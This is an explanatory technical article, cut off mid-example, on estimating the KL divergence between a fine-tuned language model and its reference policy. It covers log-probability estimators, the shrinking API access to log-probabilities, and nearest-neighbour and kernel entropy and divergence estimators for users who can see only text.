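# Nearest-neighbour entropy and KL divergence estimators, and whether they can measure how far a fine-tuned language model has drifted from its reference policy

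## Drift, KL divergence and the two kinds of access to a model

Nearest-neighbour estimators use samples to estimate how spread out a probability distribution is, or how far one distribution is from another, without needing a formula for either. They estimate the probability density around a sample point from the distance to its closest neighbours, because points lie closer together where the density is high. Kernel estimators instead estimate the density by placing a small bump on each sample point and adding up the bumps.

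Language models give these methods a possible new use. Fine-tuning is further training, such as the training that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant, and it moves a model away from where it started. Researchers usually measure this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is defined in terms of the probabilities that the model gives to a text before and after fine-tuning. The companies behind the most capable models mostly don't release those probabilities, so outsiders usually see only the text.

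### Models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

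π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(end | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, the text that the model has to continue or answer, and y is the response, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Practitioners nearly always use log-probabilities ("logprobs") because logarithms turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the same response has a log-probability of about −139 nats.

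In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy where the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. Strictly, the policy is the model together with its sampling settings. The best known setting is temperature, which divides the model's scores before the softmax. Lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

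The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and the fine-tuned policy, π, is the model after it. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that the reference is usually a model that has already been trained on example answers, rather than the raw pretrained model. A drift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used as the reference.

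### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. A certain outcome carries no surprise, and one with probability one half carries 0.69 nats. The entropy of π, written H(π), is the average surprise of π's responses under π's own probabilities. Cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), is the average surprise when the responses still come from π but the probabilities come from π_ref. KL divergence is the difference between the two:

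KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y to a given prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies give every response the same probability. For a set of prompts, researchers usually report the average, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains.

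Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The other route gives the same number: the cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, the entropy of π is 0.325, and the difference is 0.368. Swapping the two policies changes the answer:

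KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a reported figure needs to state its direction. Work on language models mostly uses KL(π‖π_ref), which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the "reverse" KL. This direction weights each response by how often the fine-tuned policy produces it, so it is much more sensitive to responses the policy has started giving than to those it has stopped giving. If the reference policy gave answers A and B equally often and fine-tuning removed B altogether, KL(π‖π_ref) would rise only to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) would be infinite.

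KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite if π gives positive probability to any response that has zero probability under π_ref. The softmax never returns an exact zero, so two models with the same vocabulary and a cap on response length always have a finite divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. The divergence can also be infinite if the reference policy includes a sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens.

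Sequence KL compares distributions over whole responses and tends to grow with response length. Per-token KL is sequence KL divided by the number of tokens in the response. A sequence KL of 8 nats is about 0.33 nats per token for 24-token responses, but only 0.008 for 1,000-token responses.

### The penalty in training

KL divergence entered the fine-tuning of language models as a brake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce continuations that scored well. The score for each response was the reward minus a charge, β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Averaged over the policy's responses, the charge equals β times the KL divergence,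 so training maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of drift. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for this penalty. The reward model was trained on text from the original model, and its scores were unreliable for text very different from that. The people comparing continuations judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also preserved some variety in the output. Later work emphasizes the first reason, because a policy optimized too far against an imperfect reward gets worse by the standard that the reward is meant to represent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this effect overoptimization.

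The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the two-answer example, the 90/10 split is optimal when A's reward exceeds B's by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. Halving β with the same rewards moves the optimal split to roughly 99/1 and raises the divergence from 0.37 to 0.63 nats.

Real training only approximates that solution, and β alone does not determine how far a model moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target, such as 8 nats, and measured the KL divergence throughout training so that a controller could raise β when the divergence was above the target and lower it when it was below.

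The penalty remains widespread, though not universal. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results with β set to zero. Drift is just as well defined in those models, and measuring it afterwards is, if anything, more interesting because training did not penalize it.

### Bias and variance

The KL divergence between real language models cannot be computed exactly because, as Amini and colleagues point out, the sum in its definition runs over an infinite set of strings. Even people with access to both models have to estimate it.

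An estimator is a procedure for estimating an unknown quantity from a sample. Its estimates vary from one sample to the next. Bias is the difference between the average estimate over many fresh samples and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures their spread in the original units.

The fine-tuned policy in the example has a true entropy of 0.325 nats. Someone who does not know its 90/10 split can estimate the entropy by drawing ten answers and putting the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 0.267 nats, a bias of about −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In about 35% of the repetitions, all ten answers are A and the estimate is zero. With a single draw, the estimate is always zero, so it has no variance and a bias of −0.33.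 Averaging many estimates removes nearly all the variance but leaves the bias unchanged, so estimates that agree closely may still be wrong.

### Who can see the probabilities

Log-probability access means being able to get the probability a model assigns to a particular text. A developer who has the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of both π and π_ref has full access, as does a researcher who downloads an open model together with the version it started from. Either can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from π, computing the probability of each under both models, and averaging the log of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. This estimate is unbiased but often noisy.

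Sample-only access means being able to collect a model's outputs but not their probabilities. Customers, auditors and academics usually have this kind of access when they use a closed model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. Some APIs also return some of the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a test request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Computing KL(π‖π_ref) requires the reference policy's probabilities for tokens that the fine-tuned policy produced, and where the two policies have drifted apart, those tokens may well be missing from such a short list.

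Even this partial access has been shrinking for the leading commercial models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in July 2025. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that OpenAI cut the number of tokens covered from 20 to 5 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for them as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty.

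In August 2026, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) identified OpenAI as the only laboratory still returning log-probabilities for its newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without them in September (*Changelog*, 2026), and the changelog's November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not mention them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra lacks that setting, though GPT-6 Luna and a few other models have it.

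An outsider also needs samples from the reference policy, and the developer of a closed model has little reason to offer public access to the model as it was before its last round of fine-tuning. Outsiders can usually compare only two released versions, or one endpoint on two dates. Chauvin and colleagues study the second case and warn that a difference may come from a changed system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), compressed weights or new hardware, as well as from further training. An outsider's measurement of drift includes the effects of all of these.

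A developer with both sets of weights doesn't need an estimator that ignores the probabilities. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods are worth considering only for people who have just the text. If there were only two possible answers, those people could count how often each occurred, and a few hundred draws from each policy would recover 50/50 and 90/10 well enough. Counting fails for ordinary responses because there are too many possible strings. Ziegler and colleagues worked with 24-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows nearly 10¹¹³ different strings. Two samples of a thousand open-ended responses will typically have no response in common, so the divergence computed from the observed frequencies is infinite, however little the model has changed.

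Nearest-neighbour methods get around this problem by checking whether the reference policy produced a similar text, rather than the identical text that counting requires. To do this, they represent texts as points in a space and measure the distances between them. The question is whether the resulting estimate is close enough to KL(π‖π_ref) to be useful to someone who has no other way of getting it.

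## KL divergence computed from the models' own probabilities

When both models' log-probabilities are available, the simplest estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) is the average log-ratio of π to π_ref over responses sampled from the fine-tuned policy π. Other estimators combine the models' probabilities differently, mostly to reduce noise. These estimators are the standard for judging any method that uses only text. All of them can give wrong estimates if the responses come from a different policy than the one whose probabilities are used in the formula.

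### Averaging the log-ratio

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called this plain Monte Carlo average k1, and the name is still used. k1 is unbiased because the expected value of each sampled response's log-ratio, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is the divergence. Its variance is that of a single log-ratio divided by the number of responses, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many responses.

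The estimate can be negative, although the divergence never is. A response has a negative log-ratio whenever the reference policy gives it a higher probability than the fine-tuned policy does. In the two-answer example, where fine-tuning moved a 50/50 split to 90/10, each A contributes 0.59 nats and each B contributes −1.61. The average is 0.37 when a tenth of the answers are B, but about 7% of ten-answer samples contain three or more Bs, which makes their average negative. Rounding those estimates up to zero would introduce a bias, because k1 is only right on average if its underestimates can offset its overestimates.

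Small divergences are the hardest to measure this way. Schulman compared estimators on two normal distributions of equal width, with centres a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The true divergence is 0.005 nats, and the k1 estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation 20 times as large. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 draws.

### Schulman's k2 and k3

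The two alternatives are easiest to write with the inverse ratio, w = π_ref(y)/π(y), so that k1 is −log w.

k2 is half the squared log-ratio, ½(log w)². It is never negative, and every draw contributes some measure of how far apart the two policies are, whichever of them favours the response. It is biased, but for policies that are close together the bias is tiny. Schulman's explanation is that k2's average belongs to a broad family of divergences, which includes KL, whose smooth members all reduce to the same quadratic function when the two distributions nearly coincide. For the two close bell curves the bias was 0.2% of the true value and the standard deviation was 1.42 times the true value, against 20 times for k1. With the centres a full standard deviation apart, and a true divergence of 0.5 nats, the bias rose to 25%.

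*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that, in general, the average of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL divergence. The squared term soon dominates as the divergence grows. For Schulman's bell curves, a true divergence of 10 nats would give an average k2 of 60. k2 is therefore a poor measure of drift over whole responses, even if it works well on single tokens.

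k3 keeps k1's unbiasedness and tries to reduce its noise with a control variate, an added term that averages zero and tends to cancel the errors of the original. The average of w over responses from π is

Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1,

so w − 1 averages zero, and adding any multiple λ(w − 1) to k1 leaves its average unchanged. The cancellation comes from responses that the reference policy favours: they make k1 negative and w − 1 positive. Schulman chose λ = 1, which gives

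k3 = w − 1 − log w.

This is never negative, because log w is less than w − 1 everywhere except at w = 1, where the two are equal. In the two-answer example, A now contributes 0.14 and B contributes 2.39, and the 90/10 average is again 0.37. For the bell curves, k3's standard deviation was 1.42 times the true KL divergence in the close case. In the other case it was 1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1.

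Schulman picked λ = 1 because it guarantees a non-negative estimate. Amini and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when λ equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions divided by the variance of w. These quantities aren't known in advance, but they can be estimated from a pilot sample. In the two-answer example, the best λ is about 0.49, which makes A and B both contribute 0.37 nats and removes the noise. In the same example, k3, which uses λ = 1, is slightly noisier than k1.

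k3 can be very unreliable when the divergence is large. If the fine-tuned policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference policy still gives often, that response has an enormous w. Such responses rarely turn up in a sample, but when one does, it dominates the average. The variance of w can be infinite even when the KL divergence is modest. For two normal distributions of equal width and a true divergence of K nats, the variance of a single draw is 2K for k1 and e^(2K) − 1 − 2K for k3, so k3 has the lower variance only up to about 0.63 nats. At 6.76 nats, roughly the divergence in the experiment described below, the standard deviation of one draw would be 3.7 nats for k1 and about 860 for k3.

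Training software mostly avoids this by applying the formula to each token and adding up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* describes. The sum is still unbiased, and the divergence at a single token is usually small enough for k3 to work well. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used k1 and DeepSeekMath (2024) used k3.

### One token at a time

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its log-ratio is a sum of token log-ratios. Averaging that sum over π's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

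KL(π‖π_ref) = average over responses from π of Σₙ KLₙ

Here KLₙ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, given the prompt and the first n − 1 tokens of the response (the prefix). The prefixes must come from π. If the next-token divergence averages 0.02 nats and responses are 500 tokens long, the sequence KL is 10 nats.

Those two figures describe the same drift, but the per-token figure makes it look much smaller. At 0.02 nats per token, the fine-tuned policy typically gives each token it samples about 2% more probability than the reference policy does. Over 500 tokens, that compounds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An average can also hide where the drift occurs. If a policy has learned to open every answer with a phrase the reference policy would use once in 22,000 answers, and is otherwise unchanged, its divergence is also 10 nats, all from the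 first few tokens.

The chain rule also leads to a better estimator. At every position both models compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and k1 uses only the one for the token that came up. Amini and colleagues use them all. They draw a response from π, and at each prefix they compute the exact sum

KLₙ = Σ π(v | prefix) log[π(v | prefix)/π_ref(v | prefix)]

over every token v in the vocabulary. They add these up along the response and average the totals over the sample. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization: it replaces a random quantity with its exact average, given something already drawn, which here is the prefix. The replacement leaves the overall average alone and can never raise the variance. The estimate can't be negative either, since it is a sum of divergences. For a one-token response, as in the two-answer example, it gives exactly 0.37 nats from a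 single draw. For longer ones some noise remains, because the prefixes are still random.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews. The reference policy was GPT-2 fine-tuned on reviews from IMDB. They trained it further towards positive reviews with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier picked the better response in each pair. To measure the KL divergence, they used the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each. The table gives their results in nats, aggregated over the prompts.

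| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation, 1 response per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k1 plus control variate, best λ | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 (λ = 1), on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The standard deviations look small because each estimate pools 512 prompts. If the prompts' errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 corresponds to about 3.6 nats for one response to one prompt, which is more than half the quantity being measured. Rao-Blackwellization roughly halves the variance, but anyone with log-probability access could get the same precision from k1 by sampling about twice as many responses.

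k3 did badly, especially on neutral and negative prompts, where the sample occasionally included a negative review that the reference policy had found likely. It also came out low. Amini and colleagues put the shortfall down to numerical instability in computing w. Since k3 is k1 plus the average of w − 1, their figures imply that w averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. A sample with too few of the rare responses that have huge ratios would have the same effect, and would look reassuringly stable until one of them arrived. The result applies to k3 on whole responses and shouldn't count against the token-by-token version.

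In a second experiment, they used the estimators during training. Across five runs with k1, both the reward and the final divergence varied widely, while all five Rao-Blackwellized runs reached a high reward at a reasonable divergence. They then trained 18 models with each method, varying the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1, and identified the Pareto front, which is the set of models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. Rao-Blackwellized training produced 76% of the models on the front, and 95% of those with a divergence under 5 nats. Equally good methods would each produce about half. The advantage was statistically significant, but it comes from one small model and one easy task.

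### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

The full sum takes little extra time, because the models compute every token's probability anyway, but it can take a lot of memory. A 1,000-token response with GPT-2's vocabulary involves about 50 million log-probabilities per model, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. Software that only measures drift can compute the sum at each position and then discard that position's log-probabilities, but training software has to keep them to calculate how to adjust the weights.

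Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, therefore compute the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one further draw:

KLₙ ≈ Σ (top k) π(v) log[π(v)/π_ref(v)] + T log[π(z)/π_ref(z)]

T is the total probability that π gives to tokens outside the top k, and z is one of those tokens, drawn in proportion to its probability under π. On average the second term equals the missing part of the sum, so the estimate is unbiased for any k. Suppose π gives its two most likely tokens 0.7 and 0.2, π_ref gives them 0.5 and 0.3, and both models spread the remainder over the other tokens in the same proportions. The top two contribute 0.154 nats and the tail contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069, so the total is 0.085 nats, and leaving out the tail would nearly double it.

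Leaving out the tail can still be the better choice. In a simulation, Zhang and Ba found that their estimator always had a smaller gradient error than one based on sampling alone, but it beat simple truncation only above a certain sample size. On smaller samples, the noise from sampling the tail outweighed the bias from omitting it. They suggest including the tail when k is small and considering truncation when k is large.

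Their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, against 50.8% with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine went from 29.7% to 45.8% on the HotpotQA benchmark. These gains can't be attributed to the estimator alone, because the same runs also replaced the fixed reference policy, π_ref, with a moving average of the model's own recent weights. The training log therefore records divergence from that moving average, which can stay small throughout a run that ends far from π_ref.

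### What counts as a large divergence

KL divergence measures, on a log scale, how strongly a response from π indicates on average that it came from π rather than π_ref. At 0.1 nats, a single response barely helps to tell which model wrote it. At 10 nats, a typical response from the fine-tuned policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues provide values for comparison in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). They computed the log-probabilities of the same 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, under many public models. For each pair of models, they took the difference in log-probability on every passage and approximated the KL divergence as half the variance of those differences. They report it in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits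 text into tokens. The last column below converts their medians to per-token values, assuming four bytes per token, a rough figure for English.

| Models compared | Median, bits per byte | Approximate nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Same design, different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.1 |
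| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 6.1 |

By this measure, fine-tuning usually moves a model further than changing the random seed does, but the resulting distance is much smaller than that between unrelated models. Across 66 fine-tuned pairs, the mean was 1.5 bits per byte, nearly four times the median, so a few models must have moved much further than the rest. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, produces a surprisingly high figure, so a provider that compressed a model without retraining it could produce as large a reading as one that had fine-tuned it.

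The ranking is more useful than the levels. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 0.33 nats per token and the 0.02 in the 500-token example above are both well below the median of 1.1 for fine-tuned models. Some of the gap may come from different kinds of fine-tuning, and some surely comes from the method. Kishino and colleagues scored passages from the Pile, a public collection of text for training models, which neither model in a pair had written, whereas KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over text the fine-tuned policy writes. A chat model may have become much worse at predicting raw web pages that it would never produce. The half-variance formula is also most trustworthy for models that are close together, and 0.40 bits per byte is a large distance, about 270 nats over an average passage.

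There is no general KL threshold for large drift. A KL estimate is best compared with others that use the same estimator, prompts and response lengths.

### Errors that more samples don't remove

All the guarantees above assume that the responses are sampled from the distribution that supplies π's probabilities. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens come from any other source, k3 still returns a plausible non-negative number but does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

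Top-p decoding, a common sampling setting, can easily break the assumption. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the others, and rescales. With p = 0.9 in the two-answer example, A alone reaches the limit, so every response is A. If the log-probabilities still come from the unfiltered model, k1 gives 0.59 nats and k3 gives 0.14, no matter how large the sample. The true divergence is 0.37 for the unfiltered policy, which describes the model, and 0.69 for the filtered policy, which describes what users see. Either could be the quantity of interest, but the samples must come from the same distribution as the policy's log-probabilities.

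Stale samples cause the same problem during training. For efficiency, reinforcement learning systems often collect a large batch of responses and then update the model several times, so the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Suppose π_old was 70/30 when the responses were drawn and π is now 90/10. The unweighted average of k1 converges to −0.07 nats, an impossible value for a KL divergence, while that of k3 converges to 0.82, more than twice the true figure. Multiplying each response's k1 or k3 value by the importance weight π(y)/π_old(y) corrects the average. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO's k3 penalty omits this weight.

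Amini and colleagues found a related error in open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization), another standard algorithm. The software applies the weight but puts π_old's probability inside the logarithm, so on average the estimate falls short of KL(π‖π_ref) by KL(π‖π_old). Importance weights also become very noisy over a long response because they multiply together. They may be necessary even when nobody has updated the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same policy. The usual fix for this mismatch is to cap the weights, which limits variance but adds a little bias.

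The token-by-token methods also need both models to share a vocabulary. If a new version of a model splits text differently, the two models have no common set of next tokens to sum over, so neither the Rao-Blackwellized estimator nor the top-k one applies. k1 can still be computed from the log-probability of the whole text, which is how Kishino and colleagues could compare models of different designs. A vocabulary mismatch rarely affects a single round of fine-tuning, but it can affect a comparison between two generations of a product.

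The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. The 6.76 nats in the movie-review experiment is an average over the openings of reviews, and doesn't show how the same model would continue a news article. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three tasks in turn. After each stage they measured the exact next-token divergence from the original model, using one set of prompts fixed in advance so that the stages were comparable. An arithmetic task consistently caused the largest increase, and Google's Gemma drifted more than the Llama and Qwen models. But their measure covers only the first token after each prompt, which is the first term of the chain rule, and would miss drift that builds up later in the response.

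Estimating the divergence is also different from estimating its gradient, which training uses to change the weights so that the divergence falls. Training software can subtract the estimate from the reward, or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate it. Differentiating treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it ignores how the weights affect which responses the model gives. The resulting gradient for k1 is zero on average, so a k1 penalty in the loss doesn't systematically pull the model towards the reference policy. For k3 applied to a single token, the result is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. k2 gives the correct gradient, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, passes on a recommendation to use k2 for this reason.

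Whether training is stable can depend on the estimator and on whether it is used in the loss or the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports trials with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss, despite the biased gradient, and with k1 in the reward, the only one of the four arrangements whose gradient is unbiased for whole responses. Unbiased gradients were also associated with better final performance. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studied language models that don't write from left to right, found that k3 on whole responses was unstable because w is an exponential of the log-ratio, and switched to k2.

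Although k2 has the correct gradient, which can make it the best estimator for training, its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. A developer who trains with k2 should compute k1 or the Rao-Blackwellized sum separately to measure how far the model has moved.

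## How nearest-neighbour and kernel estimators work

Someone who has only a model's outputs cannot calculate their log-ratios, so nearest-neighbour and kernel estimators use densities estimated from the samples. They work on points in a space of d dimensions, such as embeddings, the vectors of numbers that an encoder model assigns to texts. In a continuous space, a single point has a density rather than a probability, and the probability of a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume. KL divergence is then the average log-ratio of densities instead of probabilities.

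### From a distance to a density

Take n points drawn independently from an unknown density p. Pick one of them, x, and measure the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour. The ball of radius r around x holds k of the other n − 1 points, so it probably holds about k/(n − 1) of the total probability. Dividing by the ball's volume gives a density estimate:

p̂(x) = k / [(n − 1) V rᵈ]

V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 in one dimension, π in two and 4π/3 in three. If there are 1,001 points on a line and one point's fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.01 away, the estimated density at that point is 5/(1,000 × 0.02) = 0.25.

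This estimate treats the density as constant inside the ball and approximates the ball's probability from the number of points it contains. If k stays fixed, the error from the first approximation disappears as the data grows, because the ball shrinks, but the error from the second remains because the ball still holds only k points.

### The Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator

Differential entropy, the continuous analogue of entropy, is the average of −ln p(x). It can be negative. For example, a uniform density on an interval half a unit long equals 2 everywhere, so its entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.69 nats. The obvious way to estimate differential entropy is to average −ln p̂ over the sample. With k = 1, which uses only the nearest neighbour, this estimate is about 0.58 nats too low, and collecting more points doesn't remove the bias.

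To see why, let P be the true probability inside the ball, so that p(x) is approximately P/(V rᵈ). The density estimate puts k/(n − 1) in place of P. That is about right on average, but P varies from point to point, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. Singh and Póczos (2016), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators*, give the average:

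average of ln P = ψ(k) − ψ(n) = −[1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which for whole numbers is ψ(k) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). With 1,000 points and k = 1, the average of ln P is −7.48, whereas ln(1/999) is −6.91. The result is the same for every continuous density, so the correction needs no knowledge of p. Putting the right average into the formula gives the estimator that Kozachenko and Leonenko introduced in 1987 for k = 1 and others later extended to any k:

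Ĥ = (1/n) Σ ln(V rᵢᵈ) + ψ(n) − ψ(k)

The correction for using the k-th neighbour is about ln k − ψ(k), which is 0.58 nats for k = 1, 0.27 for k = 2, 0.10 for k = 5 and 0.05 for k = 10. It approaches zero only if k grows with the sample size. Gao, Oh and Viswanath call the correction crucial in practice, where k is typically between 4 and 8 (*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, 2016).

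Pérez-Cruz (2008), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions*, uses waiting times to explain why this bias persists. As a ball grows outwards from x, other points enter it at random, at a steady rate per unit of volume. The volume at which the first point enters, divided by its average, follows an exponential distribution whatever the sample size. The average logarithm of such a variable is −0.577. The individual density estimates therefore don't converge as the sample grows, but their average logarithm converges to a value that differs from the correct one by a known constant.

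An entropy estimate is enough to give a KL divergence in one special case, which Çadırcı and Singull (2026) use in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, posted in March 2026. Among all densities with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian (normal) one has the highest entropy. The log of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance. As a result, the divergence of any density f from the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is exactly the difference between their entropies. Their estimator is

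T = ½ ln[(2πe)ᵈ det S] − Ĥ

where S is the sample's covariance matrix, det S is its determinant, and Ĥ is the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimate. For a uniform density between 0 and 1, the Gaussian's entropy is 0.18 nats and the uniform's is zero, so the divergence is 0.18.

In simulations, T approached zero for Gaussian samples and settled above zero for non-Gaussian samples. In three dimensions with k = 1, the value that T must exceed to reject normality at the 5% level fell from 0.149 with 100 points to 0.044 with 1,000. One of their tables is harder to believe. On logarithmic scales, it gives the slope of T's average size against sample size as slightly above zero, which would mean that T does not shrink as the sample grows. They expected a slope of about −0.5. They also claim good power in medium and high dimensions, but their experiments stop at three dimensions.

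T is a test of normality and can't measure drift between two policies. If the outputs of π and π_ref formed Gaussian clouds that were far apart, T would still be close to zero for both.

### Comparing two samples

Measuring drift takes a sample from each policy: N points X₁, X₂, … from π and M points Y₁, Y₂, … from π_ref. For each Xᵢ, let εᵢ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other X points, and νᵢ the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the Y points. The two density estimates at Xᵢ are

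π̂(Xᵢ) = k / [(N − 1) V εᵢᵈ] and π̂_ref(Xᵢ) = k / [M V νᵢᵈ].

In the ratio of the two, k and V cancel. Taking logarithms and averaging over the X points gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ (d/N) Σ ln(νᵢ/εᵢ) + ln[M/(N − 1)].

This estimator is k1, the plain average log-ratio, with estimated densities in place of the models' probabilities. Leonenko, Pronzato and Savani (2008), in *A class of Rényi information estimators for multidimensional densities*, showed that nearest-neighbour entropy estimation extends to a distance between two distributions. The estimator above is usually named after Pérez-Cruz and after Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), who proved its consistency in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. The formula here follows Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*. Pérez-Cruz's paper prints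 the ratio of distances upside down in the general formula, so code written from that formula would be wrong.

The constant factors in the ball volumes cancel, and the exponent d becomes a factor in front of the sum. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged because it depends only on ratios of distances. The factor d magnifies small relative differences. In 100 dimensions, if the reference neighbours are 1% farther away than π's own neighbours, they add about one nat. If the points lie on a curve or surface inside the larger space, d should be the dimension of that curve or surface, because that determines how fast a ball gains probability as it grows.

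The digamma corrections cancel too if both distances use the same k, because each log-density is then too high by the same ln k − ψ(k). If the two values of k differ, the estimate needs an extra term, ψ of the k used for ε minus ψ of the k used for ν. Some versions replace the last logarithm with digammas, which Zhao and Lai show changes the result by at most 1/N + 1/M.

A small example in one dimension, with k = 1, uses X = {0, 1, 3} and Y = {0.5, 2, 5}.

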